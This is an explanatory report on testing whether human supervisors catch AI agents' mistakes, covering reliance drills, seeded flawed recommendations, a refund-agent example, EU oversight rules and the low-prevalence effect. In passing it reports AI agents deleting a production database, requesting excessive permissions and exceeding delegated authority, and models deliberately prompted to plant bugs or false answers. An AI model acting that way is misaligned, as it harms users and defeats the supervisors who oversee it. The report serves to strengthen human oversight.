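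An employer can also test some of this other work. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished workflows and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The tester scores the reconstruction for accuracy and speed. To test steering, a tester could plant a fault in a plan or a list of permissions before the agent starts. This is worth doing because even a supervisor who catches every bad prompt provides little protection after letting the agent do most things without asking.

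### The reliance drill

Hunter and colleagues give the most complete procedure for a test of this kind. They set out five steps and apply them to doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails.

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake should be hard enough that a careless reader would miss it, and serious enough to matter. In the email example, accuracy matters more than speed and doctors are usually accurate, so any error that could harm a patient makes the draft worse than the doctor's own reply would have been. The tester therefore adds a small but important medical mistake. Where speed also matters, the organisation has to decide how inaccurate a quick answer can be before a slower human answer is better. If it can't decide, it can try mistakes of varying severity and see which ones go unnoticed.
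2. **Assess the risk.** The email system could prevent doctors from sending anything during a drill. Most of these emails are not urgent, so a short delay should do little harm, and a doctor with an urgent reply to send could suspend the drills.
3. **Run the drill.** In about one email in a thousand, the AI system inserts the mistake. The organisation flags a doctor who tries to send that email as possibly over-reliant.
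4. **Check for harm.** The organisation corrects anything that followed from the mistake. It also watches for slower effects, such as anxious staff, doctors who stop trusting good advice, and people who switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. A debriefing should help with these.
5. **Correct the over-reliance.** The organisation starts with a warning and takes stronger measures if the problem continues or many people have it.

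A rate of one drill per thousand emails suits a large group much better than a single doctor. A doctor who sends 40 emails a day would meet one drill every 25 working days and need about two years to complete 20. A hospital with 100 such doctors would collect four results a day. The procedure nonetheless flags individuals after a single miss. That is harmless if the flag leads only to a friendly warning, but even a doctor who catches 90% of mistakes would be flagged in about one drill in ten.

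### Why the drill needs an unaided baseline

Under Hunter and colleagues' definition, over-reliance depends on how well the person would have done alone, but the drill only shows that the person followed bad advice. A doctor who approves an email with the wrong dose may have trusted the draft too much or may not have known the right dose. In the second case, the doctor could have made the same mistake without AI, and the problem is a lack of medical knowledge rather than over-reliance.

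Separating the two requires finding out how people do without the advice. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that would do this. At least 150 medical students would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions. One group would get no AI help, another would get AI advice, and the last would get the same advice plus a drill. In the drill, the researchers would make the advice wrong on one or two questions that don't count towards the score, and then tell the students how they did. They would measure over-reliance by counting the questions that more students answered correctly without AI than with it.

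That count would be noisy because, with about 50 students in a group, the unaided group would do better on nearly half of the questions by chance even if the advice made no difference. Comparing the groups with and without the drill should cancel much of this noise, and would show whether drills reduce over-reliance.

A more direct method for a seeded test would be to give the altered questions to the unaided group too. If 70% of students answered a question correctly alone and 40% did so with the wrong advice, the advice must have misled at least 30% of them, apart from sampling error. This result doesn't identify which students the advice misled, because a student can answer a question for the first time only once, either with the advice or without it. To assess one person, the tester would need many questions of similar difficulty and would have to give advice on only half of them.

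What "alone" means is less obvious for the supervisor of an agent. A programmer could write the function without help, but nobody could do all the work behind 100,000 flagged records by hand. A more practical baseline is to give the supervisor the same request with plenty of time, but without the agent's explanation or recommendation. Ghanem recommends that reviewers always record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An employer that did this would get the baseline as part of ordinary work, and could count how often a flawed recommendation led someone to abandon a correct judgement. The method suits decisions such as whether to grant a loan, but not whether to approve a shell command, because the command is itself the recommendation and the supervisor has nothing to judge before seeing it.

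A reasonable objection to the definition is that it applies to each problem separately, so it can count a habit as over-reliance even when the habit causes fewer mistakes than working alone. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one email in 1,000 and a busy doctor makes one in 100. A doctor who always sends the AI's draft unread will cause fewer mistakes than one who writes every email personally, but will fail every drill. The employer should instead compare sending the draft unread with reading it first. Reading will usually be safer, but whether it is worth the doctor's time depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

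### Live work, a copied queue or a separate exercise

The tester also has to choose whether to put the seeded items in the live queue, in a copy of the queue made from recorded requests, or in a separate exercise with invented tasks.

| | Live insertion | Copy of the live queue | Separate exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | High, with the usual workload and real consequences | Medium, with real requests but usually no consequences | Lower, though a long and well-disguised exercise can come close |
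| **Risk of harm** | A flawed action could run, or a real request could wait too long | Low, apart from exposing confidential data | Very low |
| **Main cost** | Software to insert, block and keep track of the items | Paying people to review a second queue | Writing believable tasks and taking staff off their work |

Hunter and colleagues write that live drills, which interrupt normal work without warning, give a more accurate picture, but that a dedicated test environment is safer. They advise caution with live drills where people are short of time, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or there are few other safeguards. They rule out live drills in some settings, including the command of nuclear weapons. For military staff who use AI to watch for threats, they propose a separate exercise long enough to require the same sustained attention as the real job.

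The copied queue gets less attention, but it lets the tester give every supervisor the same items and check the sound ones in advance, which makes the false rejection rate reliable. The main difficulty is that requests go out of date. A supervisor who wants to open the file behind a command needs to see it as it was when the request was made, so the tester has to save the context of each request as well as its text.

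An employer can combine the settings by testing a team on flawed items in a copied queue and then inserting a few similar items into live work. If the team caught 60% of the items in the copy and 25% in live work, the first figure would overstate the protection the employer was getting.

Live insertion needs at least three safeguards, the most important of which is a block that prevents an approved seeded item from running. The software should also hold back the genuine request and show it to the supervisor afterwards. If it changed only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its test environment, approving the seeded item in live work would run the genuine command unread. The block must also keep the decision on the seeded item from reaching the agent, other agents and colleagues, who might act on it.

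The tester also needs a stop rule that states in advance what will end a drill. Hunter and colleagues base the choice of setting on how confident the investigator is of ending the drill before it causes serious harm. Sensible triggers would include a time limit, any sign of a real incident, and an escalation by the supervisor. If an escalation doesn't end the drill, a security team could spend a night investigating an attack that never happened. Someone outside the tested team has to know which items are seeded and be available during every drill.

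Finally, drills should not take place during emergencies. Hunter and colleagues suggest having a manager secretly choose times that avoid them, or giving some doctors the right to suspend all drills. The results then won't cover emergencies, when people may have the least time to check anything, but a separate exercise can test supervisors under those conditions.

### What the EU rules ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some uses in education and medicine, so the article would not normally cover an agent that fixes bugs at a software company.

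These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. It gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. According to the law firm VdA, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system, but it does not require seeded tests or set a catch rate for overseers. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. A provider could plausibly argue that a paragraph in the manual meets this duty.

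Regulators may eventually ask for more than a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A seeded test is one of the expensive experiments. An experiment is needed to show whether people press a stop button when they should, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

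The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to recommending seeded tests. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, including the power to override the system. It also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short tasks during the working day that can include simulated anomalies. Its example is the airport software that projects fictional weapons. For training, it recommends showing staff cases in which the system was wrong. But the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so its suggestions create no duty to run such tests.

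The EDPS also calls for regular outside audits of how far staff depend on automated decisions. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement. Like Anthropic's 97% approval rate, the figure does not show whether the officers were right to agree.

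## Building the flawed recommendations

A tester builds a seeded item in six steps: list the failures that matter in the job, choose a source for each one, write the item, confirm the right answer, try the item on a few people, and set its difficulty. Testers often have to go back a step, because a trial may show that an item has two defensible answers or no real flaw.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent that reads customers' messages and recommends refunds, and an employee approves or rejects each recommendation. The shop refunds goods that customers return within 30 days of delivery, and sends the money to the card they paid with.

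### Listing the failures that matter

The shop can start from its own complaints, reversed refunds and near misses, and ask experienced staff what they look out for. Public reports of agent failures are a poor guide because they over-represent dramatic failures. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database, and note that organisations regularly discover subtler failures internally but have nowhere to pool them.

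The tester then sorts the failures by type, since supervisors catch different types in different ways.

| Type of flaw | Example in the refund agent's work |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The agent states that a coat came back within 30 days, but it took 36 |
| Omitted step | The agent recommends a refund before the warehouse has confirmed that the coat arrived |
| Excessive permission | To refund one order, the agent asks for standing permission to refund any order |
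| Wrong target | The amount is right, but the order belongs to another customer with the same surname |
| Sound action for the wrong goal | The refund follows the rules, but the customer asked to exchange the coat for a larger size |
| Description that does not match the action | The summary says $180, but the payment instruction below it says $1,800 |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 classification of failures between people and agents, calls it a "boundary violation" when an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. Excessive permissions make such violations possible. The mismatch in the last row may be the most common flaw in practice. It was the agent error people met most often in the first study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which looked at how people follow agents through multi-step tasks.

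An employee who compares every amount with the order would catch the $1,800 payment but approve the refund for the customer who wanted an exchange. A test with one type of flaw therefore measures only one checking habit.

The tester should rate how serious a flaw is separately from how hard it is to spot. If all the serious flaws are blatant, a high catch rate on them may only mean that supervisors notice obvious flaws. The shop's test also needs flaws that are both serious and hard to spot, such as a large refund to a card added to the account the day before.

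It also helps to write down in advance what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people's criteria for a correct answer often changed while they used the agent. If the shop's staff sometimes accept late returns from loyal customers, accepting a return after 36 days isn't clearly an error unless the shop has defined it as one.

### Errors in both directions

A refund agent can pay refunds the shop doesn't owe or refuse ones it does. An experiment with teachers suggests that a test needs both kinds of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, *PNAS Nexus*) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8 and others saw one that deserved 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the mark to a colleague or an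 AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| | Average distance, mark from "a colleague" | Average distance, mark from "an AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh** (5 given, 8 deserved) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| **Too lenient** (5 given, 2 deserved) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

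When the recommended mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the deserved mark if they believed the recommendation came from an AI system rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label, after adjusting for differences between teachers and regions. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

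A tester who had used only lenient marks would have found no sign that teachers defer to AI. The shop's test should therefore include some seeded recommendations to refuse refunds that are due, even if the managers mostly worry about paying out too much.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict mark makes an AI system look more competent. This is tentative because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between the groups are uncertain.

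The researchers tried to make the errors realistic and easy to find. Three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist helped write the exercises, and the team had ChatGPT mark them to check that its errors were similar to the planted ones. A list beside each exercise told the teacher which of the five answers were correct, so the teacher could work out the deserved mark by counting. Teachers' marks still differed from the deserved mark by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average.

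Some of that distance may reflect honest disagreement. Teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade. A tester who wants one right answer has to rule out such considerations in the item itself or choose a question that they don't affect.

### Where the flaws come from

The four main sources differ in how realistic their flaws are and in how many kinds of failure they can cover.

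| Source | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed failure or near miss | Highest, because the agent made this mistake at work | Only failures that somebody noticed, and few of the rare ones |
| Sound output that an expert edits by hand | Depends on how well the expert knows the agent's usual mistakes | Any flaw on the list, but each one takes time to write |
| Output from a model told to err | Fluent, but the flaw may be crude or have no effect | Many items quickly, including failures that have not happened yet |
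| Fault placed in a recorded run of agent actions | Real up to the fault | Any step of any run that went well |

Real failures take a lot of work to collect. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 reviews of scientific papers and found 20 made-up claims, or about one for every 58 reviews. The work grows as AI models improve. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written optimisation models, left out some of the strongest AI models because they would have made too few mistakes to study. Records of past failures also omit the ones that every reviewer missed, which are the most important to include in a test of supervision.

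Agent actions that people have already corrected are a good source of flawed recommendations. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) collected real faults in data pipelines from public records of software repairs. They kept a fault only if it could be reproduced in the version before the repair but not in the version after it. An employer that did the same with corrected agent actions would get a sound version of each test item along with the flawed one.

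A tester can also get the agent to make real mistakes. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting AI fabrications, calls such errors semi-natural and cites a dataset whose creators withheld the text a model needed to answer their questions. The shop could hide the delivery date from its agent and keep the recommendations in which the agent guessed wrong. The agent produces these mistakes itself, but the tester has little control over which ones it makes.

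Telling a model to give wrong answers is much faster than editing recommendations by hand. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation. When they asked which heart disorder causes a particular sound, a question the model usually answers correctly, it named the wrong disorder and gave a plausible mechanism.

A loose instruction to add a flaw may lead a model to add several at once, which makes the item hard to score. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with human and AI errors, told models to add exactly one bug of a listed type, leave the comments and formatting alone, and report where they had put the bug.

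Test designers still have to check that the flaw does harm, because a supervisor who approves a harmless change has made no mistake. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in machine-learning programs. They kept a set of changes only if the program crashed or its results became clearly worse, then tested each change alone to separate the real bugs from edits that did nothing. An expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs to be plausible in real code. The bugs that an AI judge rated most realistic were the ones AI models repaired least often.

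Mistakes planted by quick edits may still be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review code for chip designs. On the same 42 designs, they missed real mistakes by AI models in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and small artificial changes in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud's explanation is that an artificial change alters a single visible symbol, while a real mistake is part of code that a model wrote to look right. The study tested only AI models, so human reviewers may differ.

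To place a fault in a recorded run, the tester starts with a run in which the agent completed its task successfully. *AgenTracer* (2025) and *Aegis* (2025) both describe swapping a correct action in such a run for a faulty one, so the tester knows exactly which step went wrong. Keeping the later steps consistent with the fault is harder. If the agent now deletes a file at step 5 but the original recording shows it reading that file at step 8, the supervisor may notice the contradiction instead of the fault. The tester can avoid this by ending the recording at the approval request or by letting the agent continue from the faulty step.

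A sound action for the wrong goal is the easiest flaw to place this way, because the tester can change only the user's request and leave everything the agent did as it was.

### Making the flaw plausible

An adversarially seeded item contains a flaw that the tester has designed to look plausible, and isn't merely wrong. The rest of the recommendation is correct, the wording is the agent's usual wording, and the stated reason would be a good one if it were true. The refund agent's recommendation might come in these three versions:

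| Version | What the agent recommends | What the order record shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Refund $180 to the original card. The coat came back within 30 days of delivery. | Paid $180, delivered 3 March, returned 28 March |
| **Obviously flawed** | Refund $1,800 to the original card. The coat came back within 30 days of delivery. | Paid $180, delivered 3 March, returned 28 March |
| **Subtly flawed** | Refund $180 to the original card. The coat came back within 30 days of delivery. | Paid $180, delivered 20 February, returned 28 March |

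In the subtle version, the coat came back after 36 days, but the recommendation is worded exactly like the sound one. An employee can catch the flaw only by opening the order record and counting the days. An employee who approves the $1,800 refund for a coat probably isn't reading the recommendations, while one who rejects it but approves the late return is reading them without checking the record.

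Outdated information makes a good plausible flaw. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), an account of a largely automated software project, describes 16 planted items for testing automatic checks. The checks caught all the obviously bad ones, such as a yield of 999,999%. In the first round they caught only 33% of a second group, which included trends weeks out of date, and 67% of a third, which included wrong conclusions drawn from real data. There were too few items to tell which of these two groups was harder to catch. In the shop, an equivalent flaw would be an agent applying last Christmas's longer return period in March.

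The sound and subtly flawed refunds are a matched pair because they differ only in the delivery date. If 60% of employees reject the flawed version and 15% reject the sound one, the date accounts for the 45-point difference, apart from chance. The remaining 15 points may reflect distrust of refunds for coats. The tester should randomly assign each employee only one version, because anyone who saw both would soon spot the difference.

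In the study by Mahmud, GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the buggy designs but rejected 59% of their correct counterparts. It would have looked excellent if the study had tested only buggy designs.

A tester can check a pair almost automatically. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, pairs each harmful task with a harmless twin that differs by one sentence. Automatic checks reject a pair if the decisive fact is missing, appears in more than one place, or is on a page the agent doesn't have to visit. They also confirm that following the request exactly counts as harmful in one version and as a completed task in the other. These checks would work equally well for items that people review.

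### The fairness condition

A plausible flaw is fair if a competent person can find it with the information and time available at work. The late return would be unfair if the delivery date were in a warehouse system that the employee can't open. It would also be unfair if finding the date took ten minutes and the shop expected a decision every two minutes.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented attempt to write subtle flaws deliberately. It presents five datasets from Modulo Research and its collaborators for studying how people or weaker AI models could check the work of stronger models. For one dataset of science questions, the researchers asked experts to write wrong solutions that could deceive even a non-expert who had time to search the internet and use a calculator. They also wanted each solution to have a clear first error that other experts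 would agree on.

Solutions like these suit a test of experts, or of a new method for helping non-experts. A supervisor without a science degree would not be at fault for missing them. The second instruction is useful in any test, because an item with a definite error in a definite place is much easier to defend if someone disputes the result.

Extra time does not help people find a flaw if they lack the expertise. In a later experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right three times in four, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had concluded that the answer must be right because they found nothing to contradict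 it.

### Confirming the right answer

Modulo Research and its collaborators used different methods to make and check the flaws in their five datasets, but all of the methods involved some version of GPT-4.

| Dataset | How the researchers got the flaws | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mostly mathematics and science) | A model altered one step of a correct solution | The researchers reviewed and corrected every item, and kept 95 of 187 questions |
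| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | They picked questions that a model mostly got wrong by itself | Two clinicians answered each question and assessed the model's answer |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban) | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three experts judged every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | A model drafted misleading solutions, and experts rewrote or edited 165 of 198 | Experts, mostly with doctorates, checked the correct solutions and located the first error in the flawed ones |
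| Python650 (programming) | A model put a subtle bug into a working program | Test cases confirmed each bug, then two programmers judged each program |

About half of the questions in the first dataset were dropped, because some of the original solutions contained mistakes or too little detail to verify, and sometimes the model had failed to introduce a reasonable error. In four of the 95 that remained, the flawed solution reached the right answer by accident, so a tester who checked only the final answer would have judged those four solutions sound.

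Experts also disagree more than a tester might expect. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, yet each chose the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues marked 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. The clinicians may have been wrong, the official answer may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. In the CELS dataset, about 18% of the sentences were labelled "ambiguous" because only one expert objected to them.

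The programmers agreed much more often. Only 32 programs needed a ruling from a university lecturer, and the researchers removed two. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so its flaws are easier to confirm than those in a medical argument. Refunds fall in between, since the shop has written rules but may allow exceptions.

Even automatic tests can be wrong about which items are flawed. Mahmud found six working designs that had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation software. These six had caused half of the apparent misses in a set of 120. Before Mahmud removed them, most of the AI reviewers seemed especially likely to miss bugs from one particular code generator.

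An expert panel can both confirm the answers and check that the items are fair. At least three experienced people who did not write the items review a mix of flawed and sound recommendations, using the same screens as the supervisors but with no time limit. Each works alone and records a verdict, the reason for it, where the evidence was, and how long it took to find.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, has good instructions for such a panel. Its two reviewers judged each action by the information and policy the agent had at the time, and answered "Unsure" when the record did not settle a question. They agreed on all 60 answers, but both had co-written the paper and they judged only ten cases.

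The tester should not tell the panel how many items are flawed. Partway through the medical dataset, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who assessed every question, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it, although the other clinicians' agreement rates did not change.

The panel may need more than what is on the screen to find a hidden change. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), reviewers of SilentSwap, a set of silently altered programs, compared the new code with the documented behaviour and with the results of both old and specially written tests. If experts need all of that to find the flaw, a supervisor who sees only a summary has little chance of finding it.

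The panel's verdicts then sort the items:

- **Most members find the intended flaw in about the time that supervisors have.** The item is fair, provided that the panel also accepts its sound twin.
- **Most members find it, but only after much longer.** The item is unfair to an individual supervisor, but the tester can keep it for measuring the whole process, because the agent's real mistakes may take just as long to find.
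- **The members disagree about whether anything is wrong.** The tester rewrites the item or drops it.
- **The members agree on a different flaw.** The tester corrects the answer key, or removes the second flaw so that the item has only one.

Items in the second group deserve more attention than they usually get, because if the shop tested its staff only on flaws they had time to find, it would overestimate how well it catches bad refunds.

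### Piloting and setting the difficulty

The panel establishes that a flaw can be found. To estimate how often people find it under normal conditions, the tester gives the items to a small group of people who do the same job as the supervisors but will not take the real test. They have their usual workload and the usual amount of time.

If nobody in the pilot catches the flaw in an item, the tester should suspect the item first. All 12 AI reviewers failed on only one of Mahmud's designs, and its reference answer turned out not to match the specification. If the panel found the flaw easily but the pilot group missed it, the item is sound and the miss reflects a real weakness. Having the pilot group review the item again without time pressure will help show whether they lacked time or expertise.

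Items that everybody catches do little to distinguish supervisors, so a test doesn't need many of them. A few are still worth keeping, because a supervisor who misses one probably isn't reading. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, so it is risky to leave out a flaw because it seems too obvious.

Small pilots give only a rough idea of difficulty. If the true catch rate for an item is 78%, all 12 people in a pilot will still catch it about one time in twenty. With 20 people, an observed catch rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. It is therefore better to sort items into easy, medium and hard, and use the same mix in every version of the test, than to give each item a precise score.

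How hard a flaw is to spot also depends on what surrounds it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, list four things that affect how hard a fake weapon is to see in an airport X-ray: the weapon itself, the angle, the objects lying over it and the complexity of the bag. They recommend a large library of items that represents what screeners have to detect. For the refund agent, a late delivery date will be easier to spot in an order with one coat than in one with 14 items and three partial returns. The tester should pilot each flaw in the kind of record where supervisors will see it, and pilot it again after moving it to a longer record.

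A tester can produce almost any catch rate by making the items easier or harder, so their difficulty should be checked against the real job. The best check is to replay a few of the agent's real failures in the same pilot. If people catch 40% of the agent's real mistakes and 70% of the ones the tester wrote, the written items are probably too easy, and the tester should make them more plausible before using them to judge anyone.

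## Setting how often flawed items appear

The tester must also decide what share of the items will be flawed. If the refund agent makes one bad recommendation in 200, a realistic test would contain very few flaws and take months. If every fifth recommendation were flawed, the test could take only a few days, but staff would soon expect flaws and read more carefully than they normally do.

The reliance drill for doctors' emails shows how slow a realistic test can be. At its rate of one mistake in 1,000 emails, a doctor who handles 50 emails a day would see one every 20 working days. If the hospital wants 29 results for each doctor, the fewest that can support a claim that the doctor catches more than 90% of mistakes, the test would take 580 working days.

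| Emails with a seeded mistake | Emails needed for 29 mistakes | Working days at 50 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 29,000 | 580 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,900 | 58 |
| 1 in 20 | 580 | 12 |
| 1 in 5 | 145 | 3 |

### Why people miss rare flaws

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays, and the miss rate rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

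How often threats appear also affects professional screeners. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), a dissertation at the University of Basel, describes an experiment in which 71 screeners inspected X-ray images in two one-hour sessions. One in eight images contained a threat in one session, and half did in the other. The screeners caught more threats when threats were common, but they also raised more false alarms.

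When both rates rise together, the most likely explanation is that people have become more willing to call something a threat. Measures that separate this willingness from the ability to tell threats from harmless objects suggest that the ability mostly stayed the same. A refund clerk who has seen several bad refunds that morning is more likely to escalate a doubtful one than a clerk who hasn't seen a bad refund for a month. A test with too many flaws can therefore exaggerate both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

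But both rates would also fall if the clerk stopped reading some of the refunds. A clerk who normally catches 80% of bad refunds and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, but now approves every second refund unread, will catch 40% and wrongly reject 5%. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a 2026 paper, proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare. If so, asking staff to be stricter about doubtful cases won't help much, because they never noticed the cases they missed.

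Supervisors sometimes approve flawed items by accident. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" may get used to that answer and give it too quickly. A tester can check for this by giving supervisors a few seconds to withdraw each approval and recording how many approvals of flawed items they withdraw.

Rarity sometimes has the opposite effect. In experiments where people classify single items without feedback, they may apply a label more broadly as clear examples of it become scarce. A clerk who rarely sees a bad refund might then reject some that are merely unusual. Since feedback seems to influence which way people shift, a test meant to measure ordinary work should give supervisors only the feedback they would normally get, which is often none.

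The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly and adding other targets that appeared often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was interrupting the long stretches of rare targets with bursts of frequent ones and telling people how they did. It also increased false alarms. The failure of the added targets is evidence against using a steady supply of easy planted flaws to keep staff alert to rare real ones. In breast screening, inserting known cases also failed to catch more cancers than having two people screen every image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

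### When checking less makes sense

A supervisor who checks less when errors are rare may be using time sensibly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person checking an AI system's drafts. In the model, q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average time to find an error when there is one, R is the time to fix it, and c is the time lost later if nobody finds it. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ).

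Each extra minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because the person has probably found the error by then if there is one. The sensible point to stop is where another minute saves, on average, one minute of later trouble:

q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ = 1.

If q† stands for κ / (c − R), the person who stops there catches a share 1 − q†/q of the errors. When q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

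| Drafts with an error | Time spent checking each draft | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 98% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% |
| 0.5% | None | None |

The person in every row has the same skill and no bias. This person would catch 92% of flawed drafts in a test where 10% of drafts are flawed, but only 15% at work, where 1% are flawed. Real people don't do this calculation, and how steeply the catch rate falls depends on the curve assumed for the chance of finding an error. Still, the model is a good reason not to treat a catch rate as a fixed property of a person.

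In the model, the error rate that matters is the one the supervisor believes. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked figures in AI-written briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used one AI model and no people.

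People seem to rely more on what they experience than on what they are told. Buser's screeners knew the prevalence of threats in advance, but it took time to affect them fully. From the first 20 minutes to the next 20, their false alarm rate rose in the session with many threats and fell in the session with few. After that, their readiness to report a threat stayed about the same. Telling supervisors that flaws are rare will therefore probably not make a test with many flaws realistic.

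### Testing at two prevalences

Testers can avoid this conflict by testing at both a high and a low prevalence and comparing the miss rates. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this with mammograms. Over nine months they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast-screening work, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% in the session.

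The 30% comes from only 50 cases, so the true miss rate in everyday work could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The setting also changed along with the prevalence, so some of the 18-point gap may be due to the difference between reading a batch of cases for researchers and working a day in a clinic.

The refund shop could run a similar test. Suppose 20 clerks each review 50 recommendations a day. The team would see 100 seeded items in ten working days if one recommendation in 100 were seeded, or in half a day if one in five were. If the clerks caught 60% at the low rate and 80% at the high one, the gap would be 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Using 400 seeded items at each rate would halve that margin.

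To measure the effect of prevalence alone, the shop should run both rates in the same setting, such as a copied queue, and show each item at both rates to different clerks. If it runs the low rate in live work and the high rate in the copy, the difference in results will also include the effect of real consequences and interruptions.

Employers may want to extrapolate from higher flaw rates, because few could test at one flaw in 1,000. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection fell with the logarithm of how often a target appeared, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. If refunds followed this pattern, catch rates of 80% at one in 10 and 65% at one in 100 would imply 50% at one in 1,000. This is a rough guess, because two measurements are too few to test whether the pattern holds, and published results differ on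 how steep the fall is.

| Who searched | When targets were common | When targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2005 baggage task | 93% found at 50% prevalence | 70% found at 1% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 88% found at 50% | 70% found in everyday screening |
| Players of a baggage-screening game | 92% found above 1% | 27% found below 0.15% |

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that prevalence in everyday cancer screening is well below 1%. The radiologists were therefore looking for rarer targets than the participants in the 2005 task were, and they found the same share of them. The last row comes from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game that supplied the data for *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the researchers used more than 20 million bag searches and that 30 objects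 each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of them.

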